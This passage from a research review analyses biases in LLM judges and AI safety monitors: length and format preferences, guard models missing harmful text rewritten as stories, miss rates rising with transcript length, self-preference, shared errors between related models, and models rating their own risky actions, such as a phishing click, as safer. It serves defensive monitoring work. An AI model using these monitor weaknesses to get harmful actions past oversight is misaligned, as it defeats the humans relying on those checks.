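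(One passage in Soumik's paper has all five judges preferring the shorter answer. That contradicts the paper's own results table, which is the source of the values here.)

All five judges recognised completeness when it was really there, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rewarded words that added little.

### Why the results differ

The two length columns use different measures, but on roughly the same scale. Soumik's score equals the correlation between which answer is longer and which one wins, if the longer answer comes first half of the time and there are no ties. Llama's scores of 0.44 and 0.0011 can therefore be roughly compared, and they differ greatly.

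Some of the gap comes from the choice of pairs. Soumik's pairs are close in quality by design, whereas many MT-Bench pairs have a clear winner that a preference for length can't overturn. We can illustrate the size of this effect with the model from the previous section. Let d be how much better the longer answer looks apart from its length, and λ the advantage that its length gives it. Llama's score of +0.44 corresponds to a λ of about 0.94 when d is zero. If d were +3 in half of the pairs and −3 in the other half, the same λ would produce a score of only +0.09.

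But human experts called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample ties. If Llama kept its length preference only on those pairs, and length made no difference on the others, the overall score would still be about 0.11, a hundred times the reported correlation. Natural answers often differ less in length than Soumik's did, which would shrink the effect further but is unlikely to reduce it to a hundredth of that size.

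The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce values of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction even if length had no effect, yet the median over the 21 judges is 0.003. And if the better answers in MT-Bench tend to be longer, a fair judge should show a clearly positive correlation. An accidental error could produce such small values. Suppose a judge sees a pair in both orders and picks the longer answer each time, so its verdict is "first" in one run and "second" in the other. If the sign of the length difference is not reversed when the order is swapped, the two verdicts cancel, and the pooled correlation is near zero however strongly the judge favors longer answers. The raw verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release, would show whether this happened.

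Soumik's scores come from 50 pairs, so chance can move a score near zero by almost 0.28 either way, and the values for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are all compatible with no bias. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but a score of −0.12 doesn't establish that. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was also shorter than the base, so the longer text was not the padded one.

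Position could also contribute. The longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36. Based on the position biases that Norman and colleagues measured, position could account for up to 0.09 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, 0.04 of Llama's and almost none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The difference in method explains why the effect should be smaller on natural answers, but not why it should vanish. At least two of the five judges probably have a verbosity bias when answers are otherwise close, and the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that the other judges have none.

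### Markdown and fluent text

In four of Soumik's five judges, the preference for markdown was stronger than any effect of length. A score of +0.76 means that the judge chose the markdown version 88% of the time, excluding ties.

The judges' preference for markdown depended on the subject. On mathematical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Soumik acknowledges that the judges may partly be responding to markdown being easier to read, since headings and lists help more in a derivation than in a story. That is plausible, but four of the judges chose markdown more often than two human annotators did on a sample of the same pairs.

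Pairwise tests like these exaggerate what would happen to a single score. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested single scores, using judges that give answers to questions about images a score from 1 to 10. One condition deleted the question and replaced the image with a black rectangle, leaving only the answer. A judge that checks answers against evidence should lower its score sharply, while one that scores mainly on fluency will hardly change it.

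The leading models differed widely when the question was missing. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the largest possible drop and Claude Opus 4.5's by 92%, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 20%. An answer that GPT-5.1 had rated 9 would still get about 7.4 on average. GPT-5.1 may have scored answers as if the missing question were a sensible one. When an answer was paired with the wrong question, GPT-5.1 dropped its scores to the minimum. It could therefore detect a contradiction between question and answer, but it was lenient when it had little to check the answer against. Monitors are in the same situation whenever a transcript omits part of the evidence.

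### Apologies and storytelling in safety judgments

A bias does limited harm when it helps a dull answer win a ranking, but researchers have found similar effects in judges that decide what is dangerous.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families which of two answers to a prompt was safer. The 576 prompts covered misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material. In one test, the judges compared each answer with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

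GPT-4 Turbo nearly always judged the apologetic copy safer, with a net preference of 97 percentage points. The net preference was 83 points for GPT-4o and 66 for the larger Llama 3. Command R favored the other copy by 49 points, and Command R Plus had almost no preference.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute this to chatbots usually apologising when they refuse, which makes apologies common in safe answers. The judges seem to have learned that association instead of checking whether a refusal followed. Comparing a judge with human labels wouldn't necessarily expose this, because a judge that only detects apologies will agree with the humans wherever most of the safe answers contain one.

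The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points, though the change was still more than two points for nine of the 11 judges.

Padding had little effect here, and the effect it had mostly counted against the longer answer. When another model lengthened an answer without changing its meaning, judges' net preferences for the longer version ranged from −25 to +8 points, and no judge's win rates shifted by more than about two points. GPT-4o was roughly neutral about length in Soumik's test of quality, but its net preference for longer answers was −14 points in this test of safety. Perhaps a longer harmful answer looks more harmful. The direction of a length effect in a chatbot ranking is a poor guide to its direction in a safety judge.

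These were pairwise verdicts by models from 2024 or earlier. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested single-item judging, which is closer to monitoring. They had another model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, each as a bullet list, a news item and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases, so the harm had survived the rewriting. The judges were four fairly small open models built to detect harmful text. The story format had the largest effect on their verdicts.

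| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each rate is based on 50 answers, so one answer changes it by two percentage points. HarmBench missed 12 more harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories than in their original form, too many to be explained by chance.

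Three of the four judges flagged both harmful and harmless text less often. This resembles the uniform shift in the worked example, and the same normal model can distinguish such a shift from a reduced ability to tell harmful text from harmless. For ShieldGemma, the implied distance between the average harmful and average harmless score hardly changed (1.28 standard deviations before, 1.23 after), so a lower threshold for stories would restore most of its performance. For HarmBench, the distance fell from 1.95 to 1.44, so no threshold would fully restore its performance.

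Separate thresholds also work only if the operator notices the change of style. If only harmful answers were written as stories, HarmBench's false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would stay at 22% while its miss rate tripled.

### Tidy code that hides a defect

Code has a style too, in its names, layout and comments. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running judges in production. The judges all came from one model family released in 2026, and one of them scored 54 code directories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness.

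A backend service in this collection allocated memory inside a busy loop and never freed it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave an overall score of 4 to an interface component that kept subscribing to events without unsubscribing, and the human gave it 2.

The judge also gave a 4 to a utility library that contained production passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error. It praised the error handling as defensive, so it had evidently identified what the faulty code did but counted the fault as a merit.

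Wahi concludes that judges over-reward surface quality and give too little weight to defects that show only when the code runs. The cases fit that account but can't prove it, since nobody showed the judge the same defects in untidy code. The judge may simply have been unable to detect the two memory faults, which a reader can find only by tracing how the program runs. That explanation is less likely for the passwords and the discarded errors. A controlled test would be easy to build by stripping the comments and good names from the code, keeping the defect, and having the judge score both versions repeatedly.

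The same report describes a judge that relied on wording when it compared explanations. An agent and a human reviewer had flagged the same contract clause as invalid, for different but compatible reasons. The judge failed the agent because the agent's explanation lacked a standard phrase.

### Long agent runs

When a judge compares two runs by an agent, it may favour the one with more steps. KC calls this trajectory-length bias and proposes a test in which the judge compares a correct run with a copy that has redundant steps added at the end. *BabelJudge* reports results only for text, not for agent runs. In the text results, a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English verdicts (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi verdicts (25%).

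A preference for longer runs would matter to a developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several attempts. A monitor reads one run at a time, so what matters is how extra length changes its suspicion score. In *LongGuard*, for example, guard models missed far more harmful passages as the harmless text around them grew. This is a bias in the sense used here, because harmless text elsewhere has no bearing on whether a passage is harmful. It differs from the verbosity bias of chatbot judges in that the guard models were not rewarding length.

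Long runs would cause more misses even for a monitor that judged every action equally well regardless of what came before. Each additional action is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose the operator tolerates a false alarm in 1% of harmless runs, the monitor scores each action separately, and the scores follow the worked example (harmless actions average 0, harmful ones 3) independently of one another. For a run of n actions, the false alarm rate f per action must satisfy

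1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.01

For a single action, the threshold is 2.33 and the monitor misses 25% of harmful actions. For a run of 10 actions, the threshold must rise to 3.09, which raises the miss rate to 54%. The miss rate is 76% for 100 actions and 90% for 1,000. An agent that needs several harmful actions to reach its goal gives the monitor several chances to catch it. With three harmful actions in a 100-action run, the monitor would miss all of them 45% of the time.

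An operator can avoid much of this by making each false alarm less disruptive. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code flags 0.4% of ordinary calls, so a run of 100 independent calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Users can tolerate that rate because a single block doesn't end the session. A monitor that scores the whole run once doesn't accumulate false alarms across calls, but it has to find the harmful step among all the harmless ones.

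### Rubrics and reasoning

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge what to look for, but the results are poor. Soumik gave the judges a five-criterion rubric, which changed their agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by between −1 and +2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 67% to 59%.

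Wahi rewrote the code judge's rubric four times, adding tighter definitions and score caps for the kinds of memory fault described above. Exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 46%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric, then raised agreement from 43% to 52%. Wahi argues that a judge that gives its score first will then make up reasons for it.

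The percentages make that evidence look stronger than it is. On 54 directories, the improvement was five more matches than in the previous round and three more than at the start. Only 15 of the reference scores came from people, and the other 39 came from a model tuned to imitate them.

Safety judges may be even less responsive to instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 safety judges. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but rarely changed a verdict when given a definition of safety that differed from their existing one. An instruction to ignore tone is a different kind of request, so the result applies only indirectly, but it suggests that an operator should check whether a judge follows such an instruction before relying on it.

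Asking judges for step-by-step reasoning works better against style bias than against length bias. In Soumik's tests, it reduced the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. No strategy reliably reduced verbosity bias, and with step-by-step reasoning the length score rose for four of the five judges, including GPT-4o, whose score went from −0.04 to +0.26.

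A judge's agreement with humans can improve while its biases persist or grow. Combining the rubric, step-by-step reasoning and order swapping raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, the largest gain Soumik found on that benchmark. Under the same combination, its markdown score went from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length score from −0.12 to +0.14. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges closer to human labels were not necessarily harder to sway. They got better results from panels of different models chosen for their resistance to such features, but even the best panels remained sensitive to them.

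### Normalising format and correcting for length

Since instructions are unreliable, an operator can instead remove the feature before the judge sees it. Soumik recommends converting all answers to one format but did not test this. Eiras and colleagues came close to testing it when they put every answer into a bullet list, which did no visible harm. The accuracy of all four safety judges rose by one or two points, well within chance, and no judge's miss rate changed by more than two points.

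Nobody converted the stories back, so it is unknown whether doing so would reveal the harm that the judges missed. The converting model could also drop or soften the harmful part. For code, an ordinary formatting program avoids that risk because it can standardise layout and delete comments without interpreting them, but it would leave good names and a tidy structure in place.

Length correction transfers less well to monitoring, because length-controlled win rates adjust an average over many comparisons, while a monitor must judge each transcript separately. The nearest equivalent is a separate threshold for each range of transcript lengths, set using harmless runs of similar length. This would help a monitor whose suspicion scores rise with length for all transcripts, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly did in *Paranoid Monitors*. It would do little for the guards in *LongGuard*, whose accuracy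 on harmless text barely changed with length. Splitting the transcript into shorter pieces addresses the guards' failure more directly, but it also produces more false alarms because each run receives more verdicts.

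## Preference for a model's own outputs and those of related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models, such as an earlier version of the judge or a smaller model from the same developer. Khullar and colleagues found that a model was lenient when it rated a patch in the same reply where it had written the patch. This leniency differs from both preferences because it depends on the structure of the conversation.

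The "equal quality" condition in the definition is hard to test. Researchers can swap two answers or pad one with extra words, but they can't hold an answer fixed and change which model wrote it. A judge that picks its own answer in 80% of comparisons may be biased, or it may write better answers than the other models.

*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports a raw self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. Four language models compared definitions from five English dictionaries and from the models themselves in 8,000 blind pairs. Some of the 73.3 points may reflect differences in quality, because hiding a definition's source doesn't make the definitions equally good. But the judges agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges, was 0.357), so there was no strong consensus on quality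 that could explain the whole gap.

### Tasks with checkable answers

One way to separate bias from quality is to use questions that have a correct answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks with automatic tests (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. For pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, Chen and colleagues call a judge's vote for its own answer legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was not.

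When strong judges voted for their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On the maths problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers went to correct ones. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% on MMLU.

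Both results can hold at once because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and it picks that answer every time. In the other 50 pairs, it picks its own wrong answer 43 times. Then 950 of its 993 votes for itself, or 96%, are legitimate, even though it backs 86% of its own mistakes. A monitor's miss rate depends only on the bad cases, so the 86% matters more for monitoring.

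### Uncertainty that looks like bias

A judge that backs its own wrong answers may not be favouring itself. If it can't solve a problem, it may not be able to tell which answer is right either, and a judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer half of the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question from another model, and compared the two votes:

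excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

Both votes are against the same better answer. If the judge is only guessing, the two probabilities are equal and the excess is zero. The table shows results for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. A majority of three other models decided which answer was better.

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess |
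|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model has the highest raw rate and no excess, which is what guessing would produce. As the Qwen models get larger, the raw rate falls by more than half while the excess rises. The larger Qwen judges therefore make fewer mistakes in their own favour, but more of those mistakes are specific to their own answers. These results cover one model family on one dataset, so the pattern may not be general.

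Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The paper's abstract uses the 89.6% figure for a slightly different quantity, so it is safer to say that uncertainty explains most of the effect than to cite the exact figure. The control also weakens the case for a popular remedy, which is to have judges reason before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of such a benefit once they controlled for uncertainty.

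The remaining excess isn't necessarily favouritism either, because the control pairs answers that are both wrong but may contain different errors. Suppose the correct result is 40, the judge's own solution gives 42, and another model's gives 17. If the judge works through the problem again, it will probably reach 42 again, so it will reject 17 and accept 42 regardless of which model wrote it.

### Reference judges

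Most of what judges assess has no answer key, so researchers often use unrelated models to determine which answers are equally good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three such models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as "gold judges" and measured how much higher a judge scored its own answers than the gold judges did.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, applied a related design to 20 newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval tasks from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues define the bias as

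β = P(own answer wins in both orders) − P(designated answer wins in both orders)

where the second term comes from pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer and the researchers designated one of the two in advance.

| Judge | Own answer wins in both orders | Baseline | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
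| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant bias. Capability didn't remove the bias in LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote highly rated answers and strongly favoured them, but DeepSeek-V3-0324 also wrote highly rated answers and was close to neutral. The abstract suggests that greater capability sometimes goes with a larger bias, but the analysis found no clear relation between answer quality and the bias measure β.

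The baseline cannot subtract a judge's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers or bullet points, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. When both answers come from other models, a consistent judge picks the same answer in both orders, and that answer has an even chance of being the designated one. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would score well above its baseline without recognising its own work. β shows whether a judge favours its own answers more or less than GPT-5 and Gemini do, but not why. A negative value could also mean that the two reference judges overrate that model's answers. The reference judges' scores are also noisy, differing by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, about twice the margin that defines equal quality.

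Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having each of four high-bias judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five choices. This lowered β by 31.5% on average and by 69.9% for LongCat. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict sometimes raised β slightly.

### Statistical control for quality

Another approach is to measure quality with human scores and adjust for it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored the answers as judges. In simplified form, the regression is

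judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)

Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely it follows the humans, γ is the self-preference that remains, and λ is the family preference.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too high (a positive γ). Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size, so the bias could change which ranked higher.

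The regression controls for quality only as well as the human scores measure it. If those scores are noisy, γ will include part of a strong model's real advantage, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models tested. The family result is harder to explain by noise, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude 2, a much weaker model, and unmeasured quality should have pulled those scores down. The results also stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the family under test.

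### Recognition, familiarity and shared training data

Recognition is the oldest proposed cause. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could often identify their own summaries, and that models better at this also favoured their own summaries more. This correlation suggests that recognition causes self-preference but doesn't establish it, because a distinctive style could make a model more likely both to recognise its own text and to favour it. Mahbub and Feng later tested whether paraphrasing or replacing words with synonyms would remove self-preference by making the author harder to recognise. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading-comprehension part of that experiment, two of the three judges they report had no excess preference for their own answers, so there was little self-preference for these edits to remove.

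Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity instead, also in 2024. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising a text of N words is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that prefers predictable text will tend to prefer its own. If familiarity explains the preference, the judge doesn't need to know who wrote the text, and it should also prefer predictable text by people and by other models, including related ones. The family preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found fits this account better than strict self-recognition, although familiarity alone doesn't explain why the Llama and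 Mistral judges lacked that preference.

Developers often train models on text written by other models, and a model trained this way may pick up the writer's style. If the writer or a related model then judges the trained model's answers, it may favor them for sharing its own style, even when the judge and the trained model are otherwise unrelated. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a press summary of this research, calls the effect preference leakage and lists three cases in which it can arise. The judge and the source of the training text can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to the same family. *Beyond the Surface* supports part of this account, since it found that response style and the judge's later-stage training data both affected self-preference. Developers rarely disclose where their training text came from, so outsiders have difficulty checking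 how often leakage happens.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove style from the comparison by having models choose from prewritten sentences. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. Each model's choices still followed recognisable patterns, and a simple classifier identified the source of a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

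The raw scores seemed to show strong self-preference in some judges. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

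Individual judges can be biased even when the average effect is near zero. When Chae and colleagues analysed all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average was again not significant, but the estimated spread between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may well favour their own selections by half a point while others mark theirs down, much as in Yang and colleagues' results. An operator who relies on one judge therefore needs to know that judge's own bias.

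Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against familiarity as the explanation for self-preference, because each judge's selections followed its own habits and should have seemed familiar to it. This inference is weak because every sentence came from the shared list, so its wording was equally familiar whichever model chose it. The experiment suggests that self-preference mostly disappears without differences in wording, as Wataoka and colleagues' account would also predict.

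### Authorship labels

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues tested what happens when the judge is told who the author is. For each judge, they chose 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated about equally in the blind test. They then showed the judge each selection with a label, false in half of the cases, attributing it either to the judge or to "another language model".

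The label changed the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The true author made no significant difference (0.02 points), and false labels had as much effect as true ones. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "self" label than under the "other" label. Compared with its blind ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores by 0.28 under "self" and barely changed them under "other", while GPT-5.5 lowered scores by 0.34 under "other" and barely changed them under "self". Six judges raised scores under "self" and lowered them under "other".

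Repeating the experiment with research proposals gave more mixed results. On a ten-point scale, the "self" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. These experiments do not show how such a label affects a suspicion score, and the lower feasibility scores are a reason not to assume that it always makes a judge more lenient.

When a label names a model, that model's reputation also affects the score. According to Chae and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them across three commercial judges. Claude therefore appeared to favour its own outputs and Gemini appeared to underrate its own, although each responded to the names much as the other judges did.

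Operators can often avoid this problem by not naming the author in the monitor's prompt. If they do name the author, they should use the same wording in deployment as in the tests that set the threshold, so that the threshold accounts for any shift the wording causes.

### The effect on a monitor's threshold

A monitor that prefers its own text or a related model's text would give that text lower suspicion scores. If the monitor and the monitored model are always the same model, the preference would apply to every transcript. As long as it lowers all the scores equally, a threshold based on the monitored model's ordinary traffic corrects for it, as in the worked example.

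The correction fails if the operator sets the threshold using transcripts from a model other than the one being monitored. This could easily happen when a developer replaces the monitored model with one from the monitor's family but reuses the old test set. The monitor would then miss more harmful actions, and an unusually low false alarm rate would be the warning sign.

A preference that mainly protects bad work would be harder to correct. The excess preference that Roytburg and colleagues found concerns inferior answers, but they measured it in pairwise votes about quality. None of the studies above measured suspicion scores for an agent's actions, so their percentages are not estimates of a monitor's miss rate.

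### Errors that two models share

A monitor can miss a related model's mistakes even if it doesn't favor that model's outputs. Suppose a programming agent and its monitor learned from the same flawed examples that an unsafe encryption setting is acceptable. The agent uses the setting, and the monitor approves it. The monitor would have approved the same code from a person or an unrelated model, so hiding who wrote the code wouldn't help it catch the mistake.

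Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

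The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident they are. For questions with m options, the expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the second the chance that they both pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Unlike earlier measures that only record whether each model was right, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

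An example shows how this overlap affects a monitor. A model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 80 right. An equally accurate judge checks the answers without a key and flags every answer that differs from its own. If the judge is unrelated to the model, its mistakes are independent of the model's. A related judge gets ten of the same questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer as the model on six of them, so it doesn't flag those six errors.

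| | Unrelated judge | Related judge |
|---|---|---|
| CAPA with the monitored model | 0 | 0.31 |
| Questions on which both have the same wrong answer | 1.3 | 6 |
| Miss rate (wrong answers not flagged) | 7% | 30% |
| False alarm rate (right answers flagged) | 20% | 12.5% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 83% | 84% |

The related judge misses more than four times as many wrong answers as the unrelated judge, although the two have equal knowledge and their verdicts don't depend on who wrote the answer. The related judge also raises fewer false alarms and gives slightly more correct verdicts, so a developer who compared the judges by accuracy would wrongly choose it. Changing its decision threshold would help little, because it is as confident about the mistakes it shares with the answering model as about the answers it has right.

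Real judges tend to accept more answers from models that are similar to them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted correlated with the model's similarity to the judge, as measured by CAPA, at 0.84 on average. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because better models are more similar to a good judge and also deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges.

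In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, ranked a weaker model from its own family above a stronger one from another family. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. The correlation could come from favouritism, as the name suggests, or from a judge accepting whatever agrees with its own beliefs. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and Goel and colleagues stress that they have not established cause. Their measure also depends on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from judging whether an agent should have deleted a folder.

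### Choosing a monitor from another family

The obvious precaution is to use a monitor from a different family than the model it monitors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because models share so much of their training text. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families when no human scores are available. When human scores are available, an operator can estimate γ and λ and subtract them from the judge's scores. This can correct a consistent preference, but it can't reveal mistakes the judge missed.

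Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after correcting for chance. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind operators use as monitors. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the overlap among current models may be quite different. If the trend has continued, using a judge from a different model family provides less independence than it once did, and a panel of several leading models provides fewer independent judgments than its size suggests.

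Chen and colleagues found that better problem-solvers are better judges, so a monitor's independence isn't enough reason to choose it. In the example above, an unrelated judge with 60% accuracy would miss only 13% of the wrong answers, fewer than the related judge with 80% accuracy, but it would flag 40% of the right ones. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms couldn't use it on its own.

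Operators can test for overlap by running candidate monitors on the same harmful transcripts and comparing which ones they miss. Even a small set of transcripts can be informative. For example, Anthropic's classifier missed about nine of 52 overeager actions. If two monitors each missed nine of those cases independently, they would typically share one or two misses, and would share five or more in fewer than one test in a hundred. An overlap of five would suggest a common weakness, though some transcripts may be hard for monitors from any model family.

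## Leniency towards actions in the monitor's own conversation

A model sometimes monitors its own actions within a conversation, such as when a programming agent writes a patch and the user then asks it whether the patch is safe to merge. Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. Tests of this bias, unlike tests of self-preference, keep the action the same and change only its place in the conversation, so style and quality can't explain a difference in the ratings.

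*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a workshop paper, described the bias in ten models. In one test, the models had to click a phishing link and then rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Developers can save computation by asking for the rating in the same conversation. A follow-up question can reuse the model's stored computation, whereas a separate judge has to read the transcript from the beginning. In March 2026, Khullar and colleagues measured how much asking in the same conversation reduces accuracy.

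### One action in three places

In the neutral format, Khullar and colleagues opened a new conversation, put the action in the user's turn and asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the action was in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

They also varied whether the action came from the judge, another model or a person. To test the previous-turn format with an action the judge hadn't generated, they inserted it into the conversation as if the judge had written it.

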